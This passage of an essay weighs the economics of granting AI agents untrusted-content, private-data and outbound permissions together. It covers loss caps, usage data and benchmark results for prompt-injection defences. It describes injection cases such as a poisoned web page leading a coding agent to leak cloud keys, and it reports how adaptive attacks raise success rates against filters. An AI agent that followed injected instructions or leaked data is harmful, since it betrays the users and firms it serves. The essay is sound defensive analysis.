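The rule resembles a standard model of security spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm with one set of information to protect. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and costs the firm λ. The expected loss is then vtλ. Spending an amount z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds to S(z, v), with each extra dollar helping less than the one before. The firm should stop at the point where one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

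−(∂S/∂z) × tλ = 1

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of the function S, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the original expected loss. They also found that very vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that a firm does better to spend its money elsewhere.

Their model assumes that the firm keeps the information in use. They mention in passing that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be completely invulnerable but also completely inaccessible. Withholding a permission from an agent also gives up access for security, to a lesser degree. An agent's owner can therefore give up a use when protecting it would cost too much, an option the model leaves out.

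### A worked example

Suppose a company has a support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and drafts replies for an employee to send. The company is considering letting the agent send the replies itself. All the numbers here are invented. The change would add $600,000 a year, after subtracting the cost of controls and of the agent's ordinary mistakes. A successful attack would cost $5 million. Attackers make 200 attempts a year, and the company would shut the agent down after the first success, so it can lose the $5 million at most once a year.

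The company breaks even if the yearly chance of a loss is 600,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 12 percent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 12 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.88^(1/200) ≈ 0.064 percent

The permission is therefore worth granting only if fewer than about one in 1,560 attempts succeeds. The table shows how quickly small success rates add up over a year.

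| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts | Expected yearly loss at $5 million | Expected yearly loss at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | $99,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.064% | 12% | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.1% | 18% | $907,000 | $181,000 |
| 0.46% | 60% | $3.0 million | $600,000 |
| 1% | 87% | $4.3 million | $866,000 |

A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts would leave this company with an 87 percent chance of losing $5 million within the year. Willison is about right to give that rate a failing grade here, even on purely commercial grounds. The chance of a loss would be somewhat lower if many of the 200 attempts were copies of one another.

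It is also very hard to show that a success rate is below 0.064 percent. To establish this with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 4,700 independent attempts without a success, more than six times as many as Trajectory Labs made.

### Capping the loss

Suppose the company can limit the loss to $1 million. The break-even chance rises to 60 percent a year, and the tolerable success rate rises to about 0.46 percent per attempt. Testing for that rate would take about 650 independent attempts instead of 4,700.

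A fivefold cut in the loss has raised the tolerable rate about sevenfold because the company stops after one loss, so later successes in the same year cost it nothing. Gordon and Loeb make the same assumption in a footnote, where they write that "once you're shot dead, additional threats are irrelevant". If nobody noticed the first theft and every success cost another $1 million, the tolerable rate would be only 0.3 percent.

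If the company could cap its total loss for the year below $600,000, the permission would be profitable even if an attack were certain to succeed, so the company would not need to know the attack success rate. This is the strongest argument for the fourth position because the published rates vary so widely.

A cap can also justify spending above the 37 percent limit. In Gordon and Loeb's model, spending reduces the chance of a breach but not the size of the loss. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the $1 million cap would reduce this company's expected loss from $907,000 to $181,000 a year. The company could justify paying up to about $725,000 a year for the cap, or 80 percent of the original expected loss.

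The right cap depends on what the attacker wants. When the target is money, a limit on each payment isn't enough, because a hijacked agent can make thousands of small ones. The daily total needs a limit too. The largest possible loss is then the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. If an agent can refund $5,000 a day and someone checks the accounts weekly, it can lose $35,000. The payment system, not the agent, has to enforce the limit.

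Test accounts work well for coding agents. After researchers showed that a poisoned web page could make Google's Antigravity coding tool leak the keys to a user's cloud account, Willison advised that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. A thief who steals such a key gets test data and can run up only a small bill. The support agent can't use test accounts because it serves real customers.

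Making actions reversible limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, though it can't bring back stolen data. A firm can keep deleted files for a month or hold refunds for a day before the money leaves. It can also delay outgoing emails for an hour, which helps if the firm detects the problem in that time.

The support agent's largest possible loss is stolen data, so its owner needs to give it narrow credentials. Suppose the $5 million represents 100,000 customer records at $50 each. If the agent's key opens at most 500 records a day, a thief can take $25,000 worth a day. The company keeps the loss to $1 million if it discovers the theft within 40 days, and below $600,000 if it does so in fewer than 24. A key that opens only the account of the verified customer whose message the agent is answering would limit the loss further. The drawback of the 500-record limit is that on a day when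 800 customers write in, 300 have to wait for a person.

### Attackers respond to the firm's choices

The example assumes that the 200 attempts don't depend on what the firm does, like the number of storms in a year. Gordon and Loeb similarly hold the probability of an attack fixed. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) argue in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* that ordinary risk calculations are incomplete because hackers change their strategies in response to a firm's investments. They propose using game theory instead, so that the firm considers the attacker's likely response when choosing its defences.

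Past frequency is especially misleading for a new permission. Attackers had little to gain by hijacking the support agent while it could only draft replies, so last year's count of attempts is almost no guide to the year after it starts sending them. If more attackers learn of the change and attempts rise from 200 to 2,000, then at the old break-even success rate of 0.064 percent, the chance of a loss rises from 12 to 72 percent and the expected loss from $600,000 to $3.6 million. The success rate would probably rise too, because attackers would resend whatever had worked on other firms.

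Capping losses at $1 million makes this error much cheaper. The expected loss at 2,000 attempts falls to about $720,000, so granting the permission would leave the company $120,000 a year worse off rather than $3 million. A capped agent is also a less attractive target.

A long run without trouble can make a firm careless about these risks. Willison has predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, referring to the space shuttle that broke up in 1986 after NASA had flown several missions despite warning signs in the seals. In August he wrote that he would very much like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

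### Losses that fall on other people

McKenzie's argument works well for card fraud partly because the shop that chose the weak checks usually pays for the fraud. US regulation limits the cardholder's loss to $50, and banks nearly always waive even that. The card issuer then recovers the money from the shop's payment processor, which recovers it from the shop. No similar process automatically compensates a customer whose private messages leak from a support system. McKenzie ends by warning about this kind of case, in which firms can "spend other people's risk budgets".

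Suppose that customers in the example bear $3 million of the $5 million loss and the company bears $2 million. A company that counts only its own share will accept a 30 percent yearly chance of a loss, or about 0.18 percent per attempt, which is nearly three times the rate it would accept if it counted the full loss. The 72 percent of executives in the Harvard Business Review survey were also judging the risks to the business, and may have left out risks to anyone else.

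The companies that build agents have a similar incentive. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user, an agent provider and an online platform where the agent uses the user's account. The provider pays for safety but gets only part of the benefit, because some of the harm from an unsafe agent falls on the platform and its other users. So if users have an unconditional right to send in agents, the provider spends too little on safety. If the platform can ban agents at will, users and providers invest too little in useful ones. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu suggest that the platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable standards, such as limited access and an audit trail, but may refuse others. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) applied the same reasoning to security in general, warning that private firms may rationally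 underinvest in it when some of the costs fall on others.

Loss caps correct this only if they limit customers' losses too. A spending limit on the company's cloud account protects the company, while a limit on how many records the agent can open protects customers as well.

### Very large losses and shared models

The rule also treats a 12 percent chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a guaranteed cost of $600,000. That may be reasonable for a company with billions in revenue, but the loss could bankrupt a company with $3 million in the bank. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm is indifferent between a gamble and its average result, and they exclude catastrophic losses because the assumption becomes unrealistic for them.

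Average losses are also hard to judge from typical ones. Cyentia (2020), a security research firm, found that a typical cyber event costs about $200,000 but that 10 percent cost more than $20 million. Those few events alone would make the average at least $2 million, so a manager who has seen five ordinary incidents could easily underestimate it by a factor of ten.

Shared models make very large losses more likely. The Council of Economic Advisers noted that common vulnerabilities lead to breaches across many firms, in patterns that are hard to anticipate. If thousands of agents run on one model, an attack that works on one agent may work on most of them.

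Even a single large company can face this problem. Suppose it runs 20 agents like the one in the example, each with a 12 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss. Its expected loss is $12 million a year whether or not the attacks are related. If the attacks are independent, the company would lose $40 million or more in only about one year in 700. If all 20 agents share a flaw and are compromised together, it would lose $100 million about once every eight years. An insurer that covers many firms using the same model has the same problem on a larger scale.

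A company in this position needs a cap on its total loss as well as on the loss from each agent. It could give each agent separate credentials, so that a thief who steals one key can't use it to reach everything else. It could also shut down all the agents when any one is hijacked. Running some of them on a different model would help too, if the same attack doesn't work on both models.

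## How much of the value depends on holding all three permissions

The worked example used an invented figure of $600,000 a year for the value of letting the support agent send its own replies. A real firm needs an actual figure, because the choice between the four positions depends heavily on it. If agents keep most of their value with two permissions, firms lose little by withholding the third and have little reason to accept the risk of theft. But if agents lose most of their value without the third, firms will keep granting all three, whatever the security agencies advise.

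Nobody has measured this value directly. Asking executives doesn't settle it, because their answers change too much with the wording of the question, and users can misjudge how much an agent helps them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced developers who thought the tools had made them more productive. Records of what people install, approve and buy are better evidence, though none of them measures exactly this value.

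### The growth of tools that act

The dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent one or more tools for tasks such as searching a database or clicking buttons in a browser. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026.

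Stein searched GitHub for self-described MCP servers with at least one star, then added servers from a public registry called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates from the 73,338 candidates and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. The model also sorted their tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. People with advanced degrees in machine learning independently classified samples, and their labels matched the model's 81 percent of the time.

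Over 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads, which Stein uses as a proxy for usage. Only 36 percent of published tools are action tools, while 51 percent are read-only.

The proxy is rough. A download records an installation, not whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and cautions that they might mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a browser server only to read web pages also counts as a user of its tools for clicking and typing. Still, a rise of 38 points is large, and the rise was even larger for servers from registered companies, from 21 to 71 percent.

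General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate something open-ended such as a web browser or a whole computer, drove most of the rise. Their share of downloads grew from 41 to 50 percent. This evidence is weaker, since the human checkers agreed with the model on generality only 72 percent of the time. But the growth of these tools makes it harder to withhold a permission. A browser brings in strangers' text and can send data out, and if the user has logged in to email or a bank, it can reach private data. To remove one of the three permissions from such an agent, a firm has to restrict what the browser may do rather than delete a tool.

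Most of this activity is software work, which accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Downloads somewhat exaggerate software's share, because programmers are the people who install packages. On Smithery, which also records uses of servers hosted elsewhere, the share was about 80 percent. Stein found that the number of servers that can make payments, where the stakes are higher, rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. It is unknown how often agents use them to pay for anything.

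### Where the three permissions meet

Counts of servers can't show how many agents hold all three permissions, because an agent usually gets the combination when somebody connects it to several servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) classified servers by the kinds of access that data theft requires. It found 121 servers that take in outside content, 149 that reach private data and 89 that can send data over the network, but only two that do all three.

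A developer who connects a web search server, a company document store and an email server to one agent has assembled the lethal trifecta from parts that may each look harmless. Two firms could download the same servers, and one could run them in separate agents while the other ran them all in one. Only the second firm's agent could be tricked by instructions on a stranger's web page into emailing company documents to an outsider.

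Model providers could find out more, since they process the agents' requests, but they face a similar problem. Anthropic can't reliably group requests into sessions when they come through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. It can for Claude Code, its own product, but hasn't published how often the three permissions occur together there.

### How much freedom users give their agents

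Usage records show how much supervision people want. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions.

Some of this increase must come from users learning to trust the agent, but the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. They may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Many of them were also still supervising the agent in another way, since they interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users.

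By the summer of 2026, Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of permission prompts and started 25 percent of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also found that in June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent had allowed every command, and another 43 percent had allowed programs such as Python, which can run any code the agent writes. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

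Until OpenAI introduced automatic review in April, Codex users faced a similar choice, between frequent approval requests and full access with less oversight (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Claude Code's usage records are strong evidence that programmers dislike interruptions, but weaker evidence that they need every permission they grant. The safe alternative to bypassing permission checks is a sandbox, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability. Some users who bypass the checks would presumably be just as productive in a sandbox that someone else had set up. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

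Their respondents were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data, special privileges or destructive commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives the example of Kai, an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude Code reviews a pull request on his behalf, he goes back to approving actions himself, because this work affects other teams.

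### Why so few actions look irreversible

Anthropic's February study also covered 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which serves many kinds of agents. A human appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. If these figures are right, a firm could require approval for every irreversible action and still seldom delay its agents.

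The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. When Anthropic checked, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. Involvement also fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones.

The 0.8 percent is a poor measure of value, because one call can be worth much more than another. When Email-Bot handles the request for the March invoice, only the last of its four steps, the reply, is irreversible, but the customer is waiting for that reply.

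Long jobs also contain many calls. In Claude Code, a typical session has about four turns of roughly ten actions each. If other agents' jobs were about as long, 0.8 percent of calls would be enough to put one irreversible action in

0.008 × 40 = 32 percent of jobs

The share would be much smaller if a few jobs contained most of the irreversible actions. The published figure is compatible with either case, so a firm can't use it to work out how many jobs would have to wait for approval.

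The 0.8 percent figure also isn't the share of outbound actions. An agent that changes a colleague's ticket has acted outside its session, even if the change is easy to reverse. So has an agent that requests a web page, and a request that looks trivial can carry stolen data.

### The 25 percent increase in pull requests

Anthropic has published one figure that appears to measure the value of greater freedom directly. In its August announcement, it said that among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, people using the mode shipped about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic didn't describe the comparison group or say whether it had adjusted for differences between users.

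Such differences are likely because users could still choose whether to turn on auto mode. Enthusiastic programmers probably ship more code with any tool. Thorough automated tests make it safer to leave an agent alone and also help teams finish changes faster. Someone with a long list of routine edits has more pull requests to make and more reason to turn off the prompts.

Even a modest difference of this kind would explain much of the gap. Suppose that the people who adopted auto mode were already shipping 14 percent more pull requests than their colleagues. The effect of auto mode itself would then be

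1.25 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.10

or about 10 percent.

More pull requests also may not mean proportionally more useful software. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that pull requests written with AI were merged faster than human-only ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. If the extra changes get less scrutiny, some of the apparent gain may be lost to later repairs. Salerno and colleagues also cite a Microsoft field study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, in which developers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot agent merged more pull requests, and the increase was sustained. This makes it more plausible that coding agents raise output, but it is also an association, and it concerns whether developers have an agent, not which permissions the agent holds.

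An agent under manual approval can hold the same permissions as one in auto mode, but it has to wait for a person more often. So even if auto mode caused the whole 25 percent increase, the figure would be evidence of how much output a team loses to human approval, not of the third permission's value. Meta's rule requires that approval when a job needs all three permissions and can't be split. Taken at face value, the figure implies that a team going back to manual approval would lose a fifth of its pull requests, since 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. That is a substantial loss, but far from the total loss that some supporters of unrestricted agents seem to expect.

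### Agents inside companies

Coding is unusual, so figures from office software are a useful check. Atlassian, which makes Jira, runs an MCP server that gives outside agents access to its products. More than a million people use it each month, and Atlassian says 44 percent of users aren't on software teams. Their agents make over five million tool calls every working day. Nearly a third of these calls are writes, so agents make about 1.6 million changes a day.

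Agents that write are therefore common outside programming too, although the write share doesn't seem to be rising. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the share was already nearly one third. Stein's downloads do rise steeply, but the two trends may differ because Atlassian counts the calls agents make, while Stein counts the tools they could call.

Coding agents also make fairly minor changes in Jira. According to Atlassian's product announcement, they create work items, add comments and update statuses. A colleague can usually correct a mistaken status, and an outsider can't normally read the ticket. But the risk is greater at companies that copy customers' emails into Jira, where this one connection lets an agent read both private records and strangers' text and also make changes. An attacker would still need a way to get the data out of the company.

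Atlassian's users had already decided to connect an agent, but most large firms are much further behind. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* reports that three quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production beyond basic chatbots. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

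Most firms so far have not granted all three permissions, which weakens the claim that the value is so irresistible that they inevitably will. Forrester lists uncertain returns first among the reasons, followed by weak governance and confusion over which platform to buy. It also describes a "trust tax", the expense of logging every autonomous action and being able to defend it to an auditor. In the decision rule, the trust tax is part of C, the cost of controls.

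Uncertain returns have two possible explanations. Cautious firms may have restricted their pilots so heavily that the agents couldn't earn much, in which case the missing permissions were valuable. Or the agents may not have been worth their cost even with broad access. Forrester's summary doesn't distinguish between them, and a firm that ran only a restricted pilot couldn't tell which one applied to it.

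### Personal agents

The market for personal agents offers better evidence that some products need all three permissions. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots, previously limited to a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot works in a browser on a separate cloud machine, and OpenAI's plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). The main rivals are Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Both Muse and Dots can access emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

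OpenAI tests its models on this work with tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Grocery shopping shows why a restricted version would be hard to sell. Without private data, the agent doesn't know the user's address or usual order. Without untrusted content, it can't read an unfamiliar shop's web pages. Without outbound action, it can only suggest a shopping list, which an ordinary chatbot can do.

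Meta wrote the Rule of Two and also sells Muse. The two may be consistent, because the rule allows all three permissions under supervision. Dots similarly ask for approval before sensitive actions. The protection this gives depends on how carefully people read the requests, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Sales of these products can show that customers expect a benefit from broad access, but not that the benefit exceeds the risk. The $20 subscription includes the rest of ChatGPT, so it isn't a price for Dots alone. OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper plan because they had become less expensive to run, and it reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so it may be selling them below cost. A subscriber may also connect a calendar but never an inbox or a payment account. And subscribers who don't know about prompt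 injection will connect more accounts than those who do.

### What agents can do with two permissions

Two permissions would arguably be enough for most current work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field exceeds a few percent. Much of this work is reversible and already has a natural stopping point. Adobe, for example, runs agents in auto mode to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished pull requests.

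A pull request is the programmer's equivalent of Email-Bot's draft. Waiting for approval makes a reply to a customer's late-night question less useful, but programmers review one another's changes anyway. A coding agent that can propose changes but can't release them to customers therefore keeps most of its usefulness. The 25 percent figure counts pull requests. Blocking all outbound communication would reduce the agent's usefulness more, since it needs to fetch documentation and install software, but a firm can allow access to a short list of sites for that.

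Some highly autonomous office work also needs only two of the three permissions. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar API calls for autonomy and risk on a scale of 1 to 10. In one group, with an average autonomy of 7.5, agents monitored email and alerted operators to urgent business messages. Such an agent has to read private mail and strangers' text, but it only needs to notify its owner. In another group, which averaged 7.6, agents sent meeting reminders, a job that may never require text from outside the company. Both groups had an average risk of 1.7.

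Withholding untrusted content does more harm when the agent depends on it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested an agent that answered questions from stored memories. When the system suppressed everything from untrusted sources, the agent failed every question whose evidence came from them. The loss was therefore proportional, so if 10 percent of the evidence is untrusted, the agent loses about 10 percent of its answers. When the untrusted material contained only distractions, suppressing it made the answers more accurate.

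A job that needs several pieces of evidence is more fragile. If it needs k pieces, and each has an independent probability s of coming from an untrusted source, the share of jobs that survive is

(1 − s)ᵏ

If s is 10 percent and each job needs five pieces, 59 percent of jobs survive. A firm could estimate s from its own records, but *Utility Under Attack* reports no measurement from any real deployment.

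The mix of work given to agents is also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions. Operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. An agent that deploys software or analyses company data is more likely to need access to sensitive systems or private records than one that fixes a bug in a test copy.

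Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average had risen by 27 percent. By this coarse measure, agents can evidently become more valuable without moving into riskier jobs. The estimated value of building software rose by 43 percent and of fixing it by 32 percent, compared with 34 percent for operating it, which is more sensitive work.

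The concentration in coding therefore supports withholding permissions more than granting them all, at least for now. But it probably overstates how much of the total value agents can provide safely. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents coding agents because they make many small calls per job. A customer service agent might make only a handful of calls to settle a complaint worth hundreds of dollars. And if firms have avoided using agents in customer service because the agents would need all three permissions, records of current use will omit the value they could have added.

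### An experiment that would settle it

Anthropic could partly answer this question with data from Claude Code, where it can link requests into sessions and already estimates each session's value and success. If it also labelled every session by which of the three permissions the agent held and used, it could report how often all three occur together and whether those sessions accomplish more. This would not show that the permissions caused any difference, because users who grant all three may have harder or more valuable work.

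The change of default on 14 August offers a better test of auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare the change in pull requests among all Team users, including those who switched auto mode off, with the change among all Enterprise users over the same weeks. Counting everyone would remove most of the bias that arises when users choose auto mode themselves, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. But this would still measure the value of fewer interruptions, since the permissions themselves would be unchanged.

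A company would have to withhold a permission at random to measure its value. A company with a busy support inbox could assign each incoming request to one of four versions of the same agent.

| Version | How it handles requests | What the comparison with the full version measures |
|---|---|---|
| All three permissions | Reads the message, looks up the account and replies | |
| No private data | Reads the message and replies without opening the account | Value of access to private data |
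| No untrusted content | Handles only structured requests from a fixed menu, and staff handle the rest | Value of reading outsiders' text |
| No outbound action | Reads the message, looks up the account and drafts a reply for an employee to send | Value of acting without a person |

The company would record how many requests each version resolved, how long customers waited, how much staff time it required and how many replies needed correcting. It would then convert these into money to get V for each permission set. The share of value that remains without a permission is the restricted version's V divided by the full version's V.

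The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose the full agent resolves 80 percent of requests, and the company wants to detect a fall to 70 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 requests

Many companies receive that many in a day. The company should cap the full version's access to records during the trial, since its customers would bear part of any loss. It also shouldn't treat a few quiet weeks as evidence that attacks are rare.

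Researchers would have to repeat the trial on other kinds of work, because a result from a support inbox wouldn't apply to coding or shopping. For personal agents, they could adapt the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which people without professional software backgrounds set rules for consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under different kinds of review. The study measured how much overreach each kind blocked. A follow-up could also measure how much of the day's work got done and how much participants would pay to restore each missing permission.

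A short trial would probably overstate how much value is lost to a restriction. A company that knew it would never let an agent read free-form messages might redesign its contact form so that customers could request an invoice or a new delivery date from a menu, and recover some of the lost value within months. Randomising whole teams for half a year would capture this adjustment, but it would require many more requests and a company willing to give some teams a worse agent for that long.

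## Whether data-flow controls hold up in realistic work

A firm that can't give up any of the three permissions can still control how data flows between them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks on its own as an unprotected agent did. Sceptics object that these tasks are short and well defined, while the work firms most want to delegate is open-ended, can last for days and depends on what outsiders write. The result and the objection may both be right, because preventing outsiders' text from determining an agent's actions barely limits the agent on tasks where its actions don't need to depend on that text.

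### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks force an agent to change its plan mid-task. Costa and colleagues, using a looser criterion, classed about a fifth of the tasks as data-dependent. Li and colleagues then wrote 60 new tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require replanning. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and typically involve three applications. Each task also requires the agent to follow a harmless instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so a control can't score well by ignoring every outside instruction.

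The table gives results for two of the models, with completion rates measured when nobody was attacking.

| Control | Completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL writes its whole program before any data arrives, so it completed no tasks. Its perfect security record therefore means little, because an agent that was switched off would have the same one. Progent has a model write rules about which tools the agent may call and update them as the work proceeds. With about 33 tools available, the model's mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful one. DRIFT also plans first, but it can approve departures from the plan, which is probably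 why it completed more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

AgentDyn overstates the loss for a firm whose work is mixed. If a share q of the firm's tasks is open-ended and a control completes none of them, the firm can still complete up to 1 − q of its tasks. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out the approvals that CaMeL relies on for exceptions. They didn't test FIDES or PRUDENTIA, which can open a hidden variable and continue in an untrusted context. The results are therefore strong evidence against fixed plans but weaker evidence against data-flow control in general.

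### Attackers who adapt to the control

Adaptive attacks beat most of the filters that had done well on fixed tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warned that controls outside the model had also been tested mostly this way. They ran Progent, one such control, on 24 AgentDojo tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the study three times. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time.

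The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, but they present the result as one small data point. With the protection, task completion under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a broader test of ten defences on five models, revising each attack over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, the attacks' success rate against a filter called PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0 percent. Against DRIFT, it more than doubled on each of the three main models, but the highest rate was 9.0 percent. So adapting attacks helps against these controls too, though much less.

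The same study shows how much depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups:

- *Fully specified*: the user names the action and all its details, as in a request to change an address to a given street and city.
- *Parameter-open*: the user names the action, but the agent has to find some details, such as the amount on a bill.
- *Action-open*: the user lets outside content decide what to do, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list on a web page.

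With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of action-open cases and in 43.3 and 63.9 percent of cases in the other two groups. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE (a newer system that checks where sensitive details came from), the rate was at most 11 percent in every group.

Progent and DRIFT achieve this partly by allowing only reading tools on many action-open tasks, so the agent can't finish any that require a change. AgentDojo has few such tasks, which probably explains why Progent lost at most 7 points of overall completion there but nearly all of it on AgentDyn. A firm that looks only at average completion rates could easily miss these failures.

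### Agents that keep memory between requests

An agent that works for days needs memory, and untrusted text remains untrusted after the agent stores it. If an agent saves an invoice on Monday and its owner asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number still comes from an outsider. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that stores each result with its labels and shows the planner only a description of the result. To test the agent, they divided AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of two to five requests.

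| Test | Completed without flow control | Completed with flow control | Attack success without | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Sequences of requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Memory caused few problems. With flow control on, later plans retrieved an available stored result 89.9 percent of the time. The loss came mainly from the trust check, which rejected plans that would have passed text from an outsider to a consequential action. On single requests, the check lowered completion by 24 points and prevented four successful attacks out of 949.

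This comparison is unfair to flow control in two ways. The attacks were a weak test of memory, as Girrens and Wang admit, so there was almost nothing to prevent. SPA is also unusually strict, because it never asks a person for help and never lets the planner revise a rejected plan. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields and requiring trust only for the details that matter. Their sequences also cover the same short tasks as before, so they don't show how an agent would handle a week of correspondence.

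### Comparing each action with the owner's request

The most encouraging results come from *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which describes a system that makes two checks just before each tool call. One traces where the call's contents came from, and the other compares the call's effects with the authority implied by the user's request. On AgentDyn with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced the attack success rate from 19.5 percent to zero, while task completion fell only from 74.8 to 73.6 percent. With two other models, completion also fell by less than three percentage points. CaMeL again completed almost no tasks.

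A second experiment in the same paper is less reassuring. The researchers ran a smaller set of cases with Qwen 3.8 to find out what each check contributed, and PACE halved completion on AgentDyn from 66.7 to 33.3 percent. They note that this set contains a different mix of tasks. The percentages suggest that it had about 60 AgentDyn cases. If so, PACE reduced the number of completed tasks by about 20 in this set, but by only 16 across the full benchmark's 560 cases with the same model. Either PACE increased completions slightly on the other cases or the two experiments differ in some other way, so neither figure is a safe basis for a forecast.

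In the second experiment, tracing origins alone stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed no tasks. Comparing effects with the request, without tracing, let through 1.7 percent of attacks, and the agent completed 36.7 percent of tasks. The tested version of PACE therefore sometimes restores a call that tracing had blocked, if the user's request authorises it. This keeps the agent useful, but the paper's proof that blocked routes stay blocked doesn't cover restored calls.

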